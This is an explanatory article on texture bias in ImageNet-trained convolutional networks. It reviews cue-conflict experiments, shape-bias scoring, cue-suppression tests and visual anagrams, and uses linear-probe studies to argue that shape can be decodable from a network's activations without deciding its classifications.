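# Object shape that can be decoded from texture-biased image networks but does not decide their classifications

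## How a network can contain information that its classifier ignores

A convolutional neural network trained to recognise objects in photographs will often label a picture of a cat as an elephant if the cat's fur is replaced with elephant skin. Yet a much simpler classifier, trained on the network's intermediate outputs, can often identify the cat.

A cue-conflict image has the shape of one object class and the texture of another. The best-known example comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018), which used style transfer, a technique that repaints one image with the surface pattern of another, to put elephant skin on a photograph of a cat. ResNet-50, a widely used network, gave the original photograph a 71.1% probability of being a tabby cat. It gave the repainted version probabilities of 63.9% for Indian elephant, 26.4% for indri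 (a lemur) and 9.6% for black swan, leaving about 0.1% for the other 997 categories, including all the cats. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) showed that simple classifiers could recover the shape class of such images from inside networks that mostly classify by texture. Both results can be true because of how these networks arrive at a label.

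### From pixels to class scores

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs sorted by the objects they show. The version discussed here has 1,000 categories and was the standard test in a yearly competition, described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). Its photographs come from Flickr and other search engines, and each has one label. According to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), the online workers who checked the original collection only had to confirm that the named object was in the picture. Researchers train networks on 1.28 million of these photographs and evaluate them on another 50,000. The labels don't mark an object's outline or surface, so a network can learn to use any pattern in the pixels that predicts the label.

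A convolutional network turns a photograph into 1,000 scores, one per category. It does this with filters, which are small grids of weights that slide across the image. At each position, the network multiplies the pixel values under the filter by the weights and adds up the products. For example, a filter with positive weights on its left half and negative weights on its right half gives large values along vertical edges. The sums form a new grid called a feature map, and the values in it are called activations. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet-50, whose first layer has 64 filters of 7×7 pixels. Later layers apply their filters to the feature maps of earlier ones, and steps between layers set negative values to zero. Each layer uses information from a larger patch of the photograph than the one before, so a late activation can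 depend on a patch of fur, an ear or a whole head. Training gradually adjusts all the weights to raise the probability of the correct label.

The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 outputs 2,048 feature maps, each 7×7. Global average pooling then replaces each map with its mean, reducing 100,352 numbers to 2,048. Each mean reflects roughly how strongly a pattern occurs across the image, but not where it occurs. *Network In Network* (2013), which proposed this step, describes the loss of position as an advantage because the classification then depends less on where the object is in the frame.

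The final layer does the rest with simple arithmetic. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, write the score of a class c as a weighted sum of the pooled features F:

score(c) = w(c,1) × F(1) + w(c,2) × F(2) + … + w(c,2048) × F(2048)

Each class has 2,048 weights, one for each feature, and Zhou and colleagues interpret each weight as the importance of that feature for that class. The softmax function converts the class scores into probabilities, and the class with the highest score becomes the label.

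The final layer computes each of its 1,000 class scores as a weighted sum of 2,048 pooled features, so there are at least 1,048 independent directions in which the features can change without changing any score. If the difference between a cat's outline and an elephant's lay entirely along those directions, the network would contain that difference, but it would not affect the classification. Counting dimensions shows only that this is possible, not that shape is actually encoded this way.

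### Reading activations with a linear probe

To find out what a network's activations contain, researchers train a second classifier, called a probe, on them. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the version that most work on shape relies on. A researcher runs images through a trained network, records the activations h at some layer, and fits weights W and offsets b so that softmax(Wh + b) predicts a chosen property of the image. The network's own weights stay fixed, which is why people call it a frozen network. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers because they measure the model without influencing it.

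They trained their probes to predict the labels that the network had trained on, but point out that any other labels would work too. For cue-conflict images, the label can be the shape class. A shape probe on ResNet-50's pooled features then takes weighted sums of the same 2,048 numbers as the final layer, but its weights come from training on shape labels instead of ImageNet's labels. A successful probe shows that some weighting of these features recovers shape, but not how close the final layer's weighting is to it.

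Researchers test a probe on held-out images, because a probe with thousands of weights can memorise the images it trained on. Many cue-conflict images share a source photograph, so a probe might learn to recognise one particular cat and still do well on held-out images. Hermann and colleagues held back some of the source images so that a shape probe had to generalise from some examples of a shape to others. Researchers also compare the probe's accuracy with chance, which is 1 in 16, or 6.25%, for 16 equally common classes.

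Chance is a lenient baseline, because a probe can beat it even on an untrained network. Alain and Bengio found that probe error on a set of handwritten digits fell from 8% to 2% through the layers of an untrained network, whose random filters had made the digits easier for the probe to classify. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of probing in language research, describes studies that compare a probe on the trained network with one on a randomised copy, to separate the effect of training from that of the architecture.

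Information is decodable if a probe can predict it on held-out images with accuracy above a stated baseline. The definition requires the information to be accessible to the probe as well as present. The pixels of a photograph already contain the object's shape, since people can see it, and no later layer can add information about the photograph that the pixels lacked. But depth changes how much of this information a linear classifier can extract. When Alain and Bengio placed probes along ResNet-50, averaging each feature map first, the error on ImageNet's labels fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last.

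### Why decodable does not mean used

The probe and the network are trained separately, on different tasks. Belinkov identifies this as a main limitation of the method, because high probe accuracy shows a correlation between activations and a property, but the network's predictions may not involve that property. Showing that they do requires an intervention, meaning a deliberate change to the activations to see whether the class scores change. The network uses a piece of information if changing only that information inside the network would change the class scores, even if the predicted label stays the same.

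In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a small vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles on a grid. This type of network divides an image into patches and keeps a separate list of activations for each. In the final layers, probes could read the total from the activations of a single object's patch with more than 90% accuracy, but replacing those activations with ones from an image with a different count didn't change the network's answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly from object patches, yet the same kind of replacement could change the answer from 1 to 2. The task is artificial and the experiment covers one network, so it doesn't show how common such mismatches are. It does show that neither high nor low probe accuracy is enough to establish whether a network uses a piece of information.

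### Scoring an answer as shape or texture

Most studies of texture bias look only at outputs. They show a network cue-conflict images and count its answers. The usual collection is the Geirhos style-transfer set, or GST set, with about 1,200 images drawn from 16 shape classes and 16 texture classes. Since the network chooses among 1,000 categories, researchers first group the relevant ones into those 16, so that "tabby cat" counts as "cat". Shape match is the percentage of images that the network labels by their shape class. Texture match is the percentage that it labels by their texture class. Shape bias combines them:

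shape bias = shape match / (shape match + texture match)

Suppose a network labels 200 cue-conflict images, 30 by shape, 90 by texture and 80 as something that matches neither. Its shape match is 15% and its texture match is 45%. Shape bias counts only the answers that match one of the two cues, so it is 30 / (30 + 90), or 25%. Because this is below 50%, the network counts as texture-biased.

That omission matters when people compare networks. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network with 8% shape match and 2% texture match, which has a shape bias of 8 / 10, or 80%. A network with 80% shape match and 20% texture match has the same shape bias, 80 / 100, although it recognises ten times as many shapes. Shape bias can also rise without any gain in shape recognition. If the invented network above still labelled 30 images by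 shape but only 30 by texture, its shape bias would double to 50%. A low shape bias therefore means that, among the answers that match either shape or texture, more match texture. It gives no indication of how much shape information the network holds, and little indication of how strongly shape affects the scores.

### No weight, or too little weight to win

A network with only two features is enough to show the problem. Let s be the evidence from shape and t the evidence from texture. Each is +1 if it points to "cat" and −1 if it points to "elephant". The class score is

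0.3s + 1.0t

and the network answers "cat" when the score is positive and "elephant" when it is negative.

On ordinary photographs the two cues agree, so s = t. The score is +1.3 for every cat and −1.3 for every elephant, and the network classifies them all correctly. On a cue-conflict image with a cat's shape and an elephant's texture, s = +1 and t = −1. The score is 0.3 − 1.0 = −0.7, so the network classifies the image as an elephant. The reverse image scores +0.7 and is classified as a cat. Every classification of a conflict image follows texture, so shape bias is 0%. A probe can still decode shape perfectly by putting all its weight on s.

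(The probe does need both kinds of image in training. On ordinary images alone s equals t, and on conflict images alone s is always the opposite of t, so in either case a probe could get full marks by reading texture. With 16 classes the second loophole nearly closes, because knowing the texture of a conflict image rules out only one of the 16 shapes.)

Setting the weight on s to zero makes the score 1.0t. This changes no answers, since the network still classifies ordinary images correctly and conflict images by texture. But it does change the scores. The margin shrinks from 1.3 to 1.0 on ordinary images and grows from 0.7 to 1.0 on conflict images. The network was therefore using shape before the change, but shape's weight was too small to override texture when the two disagreed.

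The two networks give different answers whenever the cues disagree and the texture evidence is weaker than 0.3. For example, a blurred image with a cat's outline and a faint trace of elephant skin might have s = +1 and t = −0.2. The original network computes 0.3 − 0.2 = +0.1 and classifies the image as "cat". The network with no weight on s computes −0.2 and classifies it as "elephant". On a test made only of full-strength conflicts, both networks would give the same answers.

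Ordinary training photographs can't show how a classifier weights shape and texture either. In this example, shape and texture weights of 0.3 and 1.0 give exactly the same scores on ordinary images as weights of 0 and 1.3, or of 1.0 and 0.3, even though a classifier with the last pair would follow shape in every conflict. The cues in real photographs don't agree perfectly, but to the extent that they do, accuracy on ImageNet is little evidence of how a network divides its weight between them.

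Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that a network may rely heavily on a cue in natural images even if that cue does not dominate when cues conflict. They therefore measure how much accuracy falls when they suppress one cue at a time, instead of testing which of two conflicting cues the network follows.

Researchers often say "unused", or use a phrase just as ambiguous, both when a feature has no weight in the classifier's decision and when it has some weight but other features outweigh it. Burgert and colleagues, for example, sum up earlier work by saying that shape features in deeper layers are "not consistently used during classification", which could mean either. Erasing shape from the activations would distinguish the two cases. If shape has no weight, the class scores will stay the same. If it has some weight but texture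 outweighs it, the scores will change, and so will some of the labels on images with weak enough texture.

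## What the network's outputs show about its use of shape

The claim that image networks leave shape unused began with experiments in which researchers changed an object's shape or surface in a picture and recorded how the network labeled it. Baker, Lu and colleagues ran one of the first of these experiments in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018). They used the term "the latency problem" for the possibility that a network captures shape but other cues overshadow it.

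### Silhouettes filled with the wrong texture

Baker and colleagues filled 40 object silhouettes, half of them animals and half artefacts, each with the surface of a different object. A teapot got the surface of a golf ball, and a camel got a zebra's stripes. The background stayed plain. They showed the images to VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Its first choice among the 1,000 categories matched the shape for 5 images, the texture for 4, and neither for the other 31. An aeroplane filled with otter fur, for example, was classified as a hatchet.

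Baker and colleagues also compared the probabilities of the two candidate labels. The texture label had the higher probability for 23 images and the shape label for 17. The shape label won for 14 of the 20 artefacts but only 3 of the 20 animals. They suggest that a network may learn to discount texture for things like sofas, which come in any fabric, and to discount outline for animals, whose outlines change with pose. Results from 40 images and one network can't settle that explanation, but they make it doubtful that shape has the same weight for every class.

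*Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a later paper from the same group, says that the networks in this experiment classified by texture when the cues conflicted. The result of 23 against 17 does not support a statement that strong.

The next three experiments removed the normal texture without substituting another object's. Baker and colleagues tested VGG-19 and AlexNet, an older and smaller network, on 20 photographs of glass figurines, and neither network's first choice was right for any of them. Glass has its own texture, though, and many of the wrong answers were glass vessels, such as "water jug" for a peacock. Neither network put the right label first for any of 40 outline drawings either. VGG-19 had "envelope" among its top five answers for 19 of them, presumably because envelopes are also white with thin dark lines.

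The result was different for solid black silhouettes on white. VGG-19 ranked the right label first for 12 of the same 40 shapes used in the first experiment, and in its top five for 20. All the silhouettes were the same black, so only their contours could tell them apart. Colour still mattered a great deal, since the top-five count fell to 7 for white figures on black and to 9 for red figures on white.

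The last experiment tested which features of the contours the networks were responding to. Baker and colleagues started with silhouettes that the networks had classified correctly. When they scrambled the positions of the parts but kept most of the local edges, human accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as before. When they changed the fine detail of the contour but kept the overall shape, people had no difficulty, but the networks no longer classified the silhouettes correctly. Baker and colleagues concluded that the networks have access to local edge relations but not to global shape. The results support the claim about local edges, but they don't establish that the networks lack access to global shape. Unchanged labels show only that the scrambled information didn't affect the classification, so the networks could still encode global shape without using it to classify.

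### How the GST images came about

A network may fail on a line drawing only because it has never seen one, so Geirhos and colleagues wanted images that look more like photographs but in which shape and texture still conflict. They collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 classes such as cat, car and bottle, and 48 photographs of textures, three per class. For animals, the textures were skin or fur. For most human-made objects, such as bottles, they were pictures of many copies of the object side by side. They kept only photographs that four ImageNet-trained networks all classified correctly.

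Style transfer then merges one object photograph with one texture photograph. The method passes both through a trained network. From the object photograph it records the activations at each position, which preserve the layout of the picture. From the texture photograph it records how strongly each pair of feature maps i and j is active together, summed over all positions p:

G(i,j) = F(i,1) × F(j,1) + F(i,2) × F(j,2) + … + F(i,p) × F(j,p)

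The sum discards position, so G describes which kinds of pattern occur together in the image but not where they occur. The method then adjusts the pixels of a new image until its activations are close to those of the object image and its pairwise sums are close to those of the texture image. Geirhos and colleagues made five images for each of the 256 combinations of a shape class and a texture class, or 1,280 in all. The GST set contains the 1,200 images that remain after removing the 80 in which the two classes are the same, such as a bicycle with bicycle texture.

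To score the networks, the researchers mapped ImageNet's categories to the 16 classes using WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. For comparison, ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second, followed by visual noise, and had a second and a half to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions favoured neither shape nor texture. Among the human answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% matched the shape. All four networks were texture-biased, with corresponding figures of 22.1% for ResNet-50, 17.2% for VGG-16, 31.2% for GoogLeNet and 42.9% for AlexNet.

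Geirhos and colleagues then asked whether the architecture or the training data was responsible for the texture bias. They used style transfer to repaint every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434. The surface of an object no longer predicts its class in the resulting dataset, called Stylized ImageNet (SIN). A ResNet-50 trained on SIN had a shape bias of 81%. Its top five predictions included the right label for 82.6% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, whereas those of the network trained only on ImageNet did so for just 16.4% of SIN images.

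The same architecture can therefore fall on either side of the 50% line, depending on its training images. Smaller changes to training also affect texture bias. Hermann and colleagues found that adding colour distortion, noise and blur to the images lowers it substantially, while random cropping raises it.

### What is wrong with the images

The GST set became the standard test of texture bias, and most of the later dispute is about its images. Burgert and colleagues make three objections to the set.

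Kim and colleagues first argue that the texture cue also includes colours and pieces of contour from the texture photograph. A photograph of many bottles still contains bottle-shaped edges, and a network that answers "bottle" might be responding to those edges. To check for this, they compared networks' accuracy on each class in the GST cues with their accuracy on images that contain only shape. If the GST shape cue contained only shape, accuracy on it should correlate with accuracy on both silhouettes and edge drawings, but it correlated only with accuracy on edge drawings. Accuracy on the texture cue should be unrelated to accuracy on either, but it was partly correlated with both.

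The second objection is that style transfer applies texture to the background as well as the object. When a cat is given elephant-skin texture, the background gets it too, so the texture is present at every position and the cat's outline at only a few. Since ResNet-50 averages its features over all positions, texture gains an advantage that has little to do with how the network weights the two cues on a normal photograph.

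Part of the texture bias that the GST set measures comes from the backgrounds of its images. Geirhos and colleagues found a weaker texture bias in a control experiment that used filled silhouettes on a white background, much like those of Baker and colleagues. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) blanked out the background of cue-conflict images and measured 86 networks again. Shape bias rose consistently and substantially, although the networks had not changed. For ordinary networks, the gain was about as large as the gain from stylised training on the original images. The narrow 23–17 result for VGG-19 also fits this pattern.

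The third objection is that the human volunteers answered by clicking on icons that were small silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape. This could inflate the human figure of 95.9%, but it does not affect the figure for ResNet-50.

Kim and colleagues add that the method does not balance the strength of the two cues. In one GST image, elephant skin makes the shape of a keyboard unrecognisable. They asked 22 people to name both cues in GST images, and on average they named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture 42%. People may choose shape so often in part because they can't tell what the texture is. For networks, texture seems to be the stronger cue.

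Kim and colleagues also criticise the usual scoring procedure, which ignores every ImageNet category outside the chosen classes. If a network's first three answers to a cat-shaped image are "rabbit", "cat" and "dog", and "rabbit" isn't on the list, the network gets credit for "cat". Scored this way, ImageNet-trained convolutional networks have an average accuracy of 20% for shape and 30% for texture. When all labels count, the figures fall to 4% and 21%, so about three quarters of the answers match neither cue. For ResNet-50, however, the shape bias barely changes, from 22% with the restricted labels to just under 20% with all of them. Restricting the labels exaggerates how well the network recognises either cue, but it doesn't create the preference for texture.

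### Removing one cue at a time

For their own tests, in which they suppress one cue at a time, Burgert and colleagues took 50 photographs for each of 16 classes.

To suppress shape, the researchers cut the image into a grid and shuffled the pieces. On an image 224 pixels wide, a 3×3 grid gives pieces about 75 pixels across, so an ear or a wheel may survive whole while the object's layout is lost. They call this suppressing global shape. A 6×6 grid gives pieces about 37 pixels across, so the cuts also run through the parts. They call this suppressing local shape.

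To suppress texture, they used a bilateral filter, which replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, giving more weight to those of similar colour. The colours within a patch of fur are similar, so the hairs blur together. The colours on either side of the animal's edge differ, so the filter mixes them very little and the edge stays fairly sharp.

The table gives the share of accuracy that remained under each condition in Burgert and colleagues' experiment. CLIP is a transformer trained on pairs of images and captions.

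| Suppressed cue | Humans | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global shape (3×3 shuffle) | 97% | 83% | 94% | 96% |
| Local shape (6×6 shuffle) | 76% | 28% | 62% | 76% |
| Texture (bilateral filter) | 98% | 80% | 87% | 95% |
| Colour (greyscale) | 100% | 92% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 loses far more accuracy from the 6×6 shuffle than from the filter. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no inherent texture bias and rely mainly on local shape. They add that modern training reduces this reliance considerably, since a ResNet-50 trained longer with stronger augmentation keeps 62% of its accuracy instead of 28%.

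The comparison is less even than it looks in the table, because the shuffle removes more of an image's shape than the bilateral filter removes of its texture. Burgert and colleagues measured both effects on ImageNet photographs. By their measures of fine detail, the bilateral filter leaves about 52% of the texture, while the 6×6 shuffle leaves about 18% of the edge structure. A stronger texture filter would probably lower accuracy further, but it would also damage edges, which is why they chose this one.

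The results also depend on the choice of photographs and classes. Most of the 800 photographs were those a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, and 16 broad classes are easier to tell apart than 1,000 narrow ones. On the full set of ImageNet classes, the share of accuracy retained averaged 62% without texture and 24% without local shape. Texture therefore matters more on the task the network was trained for than the table suggests, but still less than local shape.

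Shuffling also creates seams between the pieces. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues copied the seams of a shuffled image onto the intact one. With an 8×8 grid, the seams alone brought the basic ResNet-50 down to 54%, compared with 7% for real shuffling. With a 4×4 grid, the figures were 81% and 55%. The seams could therefore explain nearly half of the loss, and the rest must come from the broken structure. However, the seams also interrupt some contours, so they remove a little shape themselves.

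*CNNs Don't See Shape* (Kayyam, 2026), a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, defends the older view. Kayyam objects that suppressing a cue does not remove it completely, so what remains may still drive the classification, a limitation that Burgert and colleagues acknowledge. Kayyam also accepts that the GST backgrounds are a problem and recommends Baker and colleagues' design, which puts texture only on the object. But that design produced the narrow margin of 23 to 17, so it is a weak basis for claiming that texture dominates ImageNet-trained networks. Kayyam's own evidence comes from small networks trained on artificial shapes.

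Kayyam's paper more usefully distinguishes sensitivity to shape from dominance of shape. In the earlier two-feature classifier, with the score 0.3s + 1.0t, texture decides the classification whenever the two cues conflict. Yet removing texture completely leaves a score of 0.3s, which still has the correct sign for every ordinary photograph, so the classifier keeps 100% of its accuracy. Similarly, the 80% of its accuracy that ResNet-50 keeps under a texture filter shows that other cues are usually enough to classify an image, but not which cue would decide the classification in a conflict.

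The 28% figure is harder to dismiss. Removing shape does not lower the two-feature classifier's accuracy either, but a loss of 72% means that a texture-biased ResNet-50 depends heavily on something that shuffling destroys. Local contour is the obvious candidate, though shuffling would also disrupt patterns wider than 37 pixels, such as the spacing of a giraffe's patches.

Kim and colleagues built images that contain one cue each, which avoids both conflict between cues and partial removal of a cue. Their dataset, REFINED-BIAS, has ten classes with a distinctive shape, such as hourglass, and ten with a distinctive surface, such as strawberry, with 300 images per class. The shape images show white contours on black. The texture images show rearranged patches from inside the object, without its boundary. The score is the average of 1/r, where r is the rank of the correct label among all the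 network's answers, so a correct first choice scores 1 and a correct second choice scores 1/2. ResNet-50 scores 0.56 on shape and 0.57 on texture.

These near-equal scores come from different classes, each of which Kim and colleagues picked because one cue identifies it well, so they don't measure how the network would weigh the two cues for a cat. The scores show that an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 can classify some objects from contours alone, which neither AlexNet nor VGG-19 managed with the 2018 line drawings.

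Adversarial training can raise a network's shape bias while making its shape recognition worse. This training exposes the network to images with tiny changes designed to cause errors. In the comparison by Kim and colleagues, one kind of adversarial training, with the strongest perturbations tested, raised ResNet-50's shape bias on the GST set from 22% to 74%, while the network's score on the pure shape images fell from 0.56 to 0.43.

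### The same pieces, a different animal

None of these tests isolates the arrangement of an object's parts, because shuffling an image breaks its contours as well as the arrangement, and a contour drawing contains both. Doshi and colleagues separate the two with visual anagrams, which are pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces form a wolf in one picture and an elephant in the other.

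The pairs come from a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by a text description. At each step, the model computes one correction that makes the image look more like a wolf. It then rearranges the pieces of the image and computes a second correction that makes the new arrangement look more like an elephant. It moves the second correction back to the original positions and adds it to the first, so the same pieces gradually come to look like a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

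The test has 72 pairs drawn from nine kinds of animal. A network scores a point only if it labels both pictures in a pair correctly:

Configural Shape Score = pairs with both pictures correct / all pairs

Random guessing among nine animals would get both pictures right 1 time in 81, or about 1.2%. A network that responds only to which pieces are present, not where they are, would tend to give both pictures the same label and score zero. Unlike shape bias, the score can't rise merely because the network has become worse at recognising texture.

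ResNet-50 got 12 of the 72 pairs right (16.67%). BagNets, ResNet variants limited to windows of at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels, got between one and four right. This suggests that networks can't do well using only the joins between neighbouring pieces. The best transformers came close to human performance. SigLIP, which was trained on images with captions, scored 77.78%, while a transformer of the same size trained on ImageNet labels scored 23.61%. The two were almost equally accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs, at 75% and 76%.

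Training on stylised images, which had greatly raised ResNet-50's shape bias, had little or no effect on this score, and the same was true of adversarial training. Across all 86 networks, shape bias explains only about 41% of the variation in the score. A network can therefore learn to prefer contours to surface patterns without learning much about how an object's parts fit together.

Kayyam argues that texture bias comes from the architecture of convolutional networks and that more data or augmentation won't remove it. The 81% shape bias after training on SIN contradicts this for the GST set. The claim is more plausible for arrangement, since pooling discards position and stylised training didn't help. Doshi and colleagues also found that a high-scoring transformer lost its ability on the anagrams when they stopped its middle layers from combining information across distant parts of the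 image. But the large gap between two transformers of the same size shows that training also matters a great deal for arrangement.

The anagrams are generated paintings in black paint on grey, so a network may fail partly because the style is unfamiliar. The scoring also considers only the nine animals, the kind of restriction that Kim and colleagues criticise. This favours the networks, because a network gets credit for "wolf" even if a category outside the nine scored higher. ResNet-50's count of 12 pairs is therefore, if anything, too high.

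### Which kind of shape the networks neglect

In the paper's published abstract, Kayyam attributes much of the dispute to confusing sensitivity to local contours with an understanding of global shape. The experiments support this. Much of the disagreement over whether networks are texture-biased disappears once "shape" is defined more precisely.

Local contour does affect classification in standard ImageNet-trained networks. VGG-19 ranked the right label first, out of 1,000, for 12 of 40 black silhouettes, which it could not have done if contours had no weight in its decisions. Changing the fine detail of the contours destroyed that ability, and ResNet-50 lost most of its accuracy when photographs were cut into small pieces. When a network classifies a cue-conflict image by texture instead of local contour, the best explanation is that texture has more weight in the decision. The GST images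 make this more likely because texture covers their backgrounds as well.

The evidence points to a much smaller role for the global outline. VGG-19 and AlexNet recognised some silhouettes, but scrambling the parts of the silhouettes they classified correctly didn't change the labels. Pieces of the outline were enough, and the whole outline seems to have added little. This result comes from two old networks and a small set of images, so it may not apply to later networks.

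Standard convolutional networks neglect the arrangement of parts more clearly than any other aspect of shape, though the evidence fits a small weight on arrangement better than none. When Burgert and colleagues cut images into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the pieces, the basic ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy. The 17% loss suggests that arrangement has some influence, although broken contours and seams may account for part of it. ResNet-50 also failed on five out of six anagram pairs, but it solved 12, compared with about one expected by chance and four for the best BagNet.

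Output tests can't show whether the arrangement of a picture's pieces has little influence because the final layer gives it little weight or because earlier layers barely encode it. Doshi and colleagues compared activations directly and found that, at every layer of ResNet-50, two pictures made of the same pieces produced more similar activations than two pictures of the same animal made of different pieces. This suggests that the pieces dominate what the network encodes. But their measure compares all the features at once, so it could miss a few features that encode the arrangement. A probe trained to predict shape can give those features most of the weight.

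## Linear probes for shape in frozen ImageNet networks

Hermann and colleagues trained such probes on two texture-biased networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) cites this experiment to support the point that shape may remain encoded in a network without determining its output.

### What the probes recovered

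Both networks were trained on center crops, the middle of each photograph. Standard training uses random crops, which often cut off part of the object and raise texture bias. The ResNet-50 that Hermann and colleagues probed had a shape bias of 25.9%, compared with 19.5% for one they trained on random crops, so it was slightly less texture-biased than the usual ResNet-50.

AlexNet's convolutional layers lead into three fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. The researchers placed probes on the last convolutional layer and the first two fully connected layers. In ResNet-50, they placed them just before and after global average pooling. At each point they trained one probe to predict the shape class of GST images and another to predict their texture class. Chance accuracy was 6.25% for both. They repeated this on five splits of the images and averaged the accuracy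 on held-out images.

The table compares the probes on convolutional activations with the labels that the same networks gave to GST images.

| | AlexNet | ResNet-50 (before pooling) |
|---|---|---|
| Shape probe accuracy | 77.9% | 66.2% |
| Texture probe accuracy | 65.6% | 80.9% |
| Network's own shape match | 19.3% | 15.7% |
| Network's own texture match | 32.1% | 44.9% |

ResNet-50's shape probe identified the shape correctly about four times as often as the network labelled an image by its shape, a gap of about 50 percentage points. But the gap for texture, the cue that the network mostly follows, was also 36 points, so a probe can do much better than the network's own labels even on a cue that the network clearly uses.

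Some of each gap is unavoidable, because the network gives each image only one label, which can't match both cues, while both probes can be right about the same image. A rough correction is to leave out the images that the network labelled by the other cue. ResNet-50 labelled 15.7% of all the images by shape and 44.9% by texture. With the correction, these figures rise to 28% (15.7 / 55.1) for shape and 53% (44.9 / 84.3) for texture. The shape probe is then ahead of the network by 38 points and the texture probe by 28.

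This correction is crude, because the images that a network doesn't classify by texture probably have an unusually clear shape or a weak texture. Still, it suggests that much of the 50-point gap is not specific to shape.

### The decline towards the output

Shape was easier to decode than texture throughout AlexNet's convolutional layers, although texture accuracy rose from layer to layer. Shape accuracy fell in the fully connected layers, while texture accuracy kept rising. Shape accuracy also fell across ResNet-50's pooling step. Hermann and colleagues infer that the classification layers of these networks remove shape information.

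For ResNet-50, it is possible to work out what kind of information pooling can remove. Let F(k,p) be the activation of feature map k at position p, where p runs over the 49 positions of the 7×7 grid. A probe before pooling computes each class score as a sum, over all k and p, of

w(k,p) × F(k,p)

A linear probe after pooling applies a single weight v(k) to the mean of each map k. This is the same as a probe before pooling with w(k,p) = v(k) / 49 at every position p, so a linear probe before pooling can make any classification that one after pooling can. The extra accuracy before pooling must come from giving different positions different weights.

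Kayyam's argument that pooling discards the spatial relations that define global shape would explain the decline. But a probe could be more accurate before pooling without using the arrangement of the object's parts. Texture also fills the background of GST images, so a probe with separate weights for each position could do better by giving little weight to the edges of the image, where there is often no object.

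ResNet-50's final layer receives only the pooled features, so the fairest comparison for the 15.7% shape match of its labels is the shape probe's accuracy after pooling, which was lower than 66.2%.

The loss of shape information in AlexNet's fully connected layers can explain very little of its texture bias. In an appendix, Hermann and colleagues trained a linear classifier directly on the last convolutional layer, where shape was still highly decodable, to predict ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Its shape match was 18.2%, compared with 17.5% when they instead retrained the fully connected layers on the same frozen activations.

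This AlexNet was trained on random crops, so it is not the one the researchers probed for shape, but the two experiments are similar enough to compare. A linear classifier on AlexNet's last convolutional layer got the shape right for 77.9% of held-out GST images when it was trained on GST shape labels, and for 18.2% when it was trained on ImageNet. The gap of nearly 60 points seems to come mostly from how the classifier was trained, rather than from what the later layers removed.

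Zeman, Ritchie and colleagues (2020), in *Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found a related trend with a different method. They used two sets of images in which object shape and category varied separately, and correlated both properties with the activations at each layer of several networks. Category information was independent of shape and peaked in the last fully connected layer of every network. This fits the idea that the last layers organise activations around the labels, but it doesn't confirm the AlexNet result, because category is not the same as texture.

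### Why the nearest images share a texture

Hermann and colleagues also tested which images have similar activations. For each GST image, they found the five nearest neighbours by Euclidean distance, excluding images made from the same object or texture photograph. They used these neighbours to classify the image as a match by shape, texture, both or neither.

For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels, 60.5% of images matched by texture, 4.3% by shape, 2.2% by both and 33.0% by neither. Random matching would not favor texture, because the design of the GST set means that about 5% of the eligible images should share a given image's shape class and about 4% its texture class.

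Shape can be easy to decode even when distances between images depend mostly on texture. Euclidean distance combines the differences in all features, whereas a probe can ignore most features. Suppose a network represents each image with two numbers, s and 5t, where s (shape) and t (texture) are again +1 for a cat and −1 for an elephant. Images that differ only in shape are 2 apart, while images that differ only in texture are 10 apart. Every image's nearest neighbours share its texture, yet a probe that uses only the first number can identify every image's shape.

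Distances between images don't show what the network uses either, because the final layer could give the second number no weight even if the images differ greatly in it.

The images probably contribute to the difference in scale. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) turned the backgrounds of cue-conflict images white and then gradually restored the original texture. ResNet-50's preference for texture rose linearly as the background returned. The experiment measured only labels, but the extra texture should also increase the distance between the activations of images with different textures.

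The neighbour test used a different version of ResNet-50 from the probe experiment and took the activations after pooling, whereas the 66.2% comes from before pooling. It also excluded images that shared a source photograph, which the probe experiment did not fully do. The gap between 4.3% and 66.2% is therefore partly due to the difference in procedure. In AlexNet, too, the results of the two tests are only loosely related. At its last convolutional layer, 10.2% of images matched by shape, 12.6% by texture and 75.8% by neither, although the probes on the center-crop AlexNet decoded both cues well from the same layer.

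Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, ran a related test on a wider range of networks. They used photographs repainted in various artistic styles to train a linear map that divides a network's activations into a "content" part, a "style" part and a remainder. The map had to place images of the same scene close together in the content part, and images in the same style close together in the style part.

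When they applied the maps to cue-conflict images, neighbours in the content part tended to share a shape class, while neighbours in the style part tended to share a texture class. The separation was incomplete, since texture matches were common in both parts. The cue that neighbours share therefore depends on which directions in the activations are used to measure distance.

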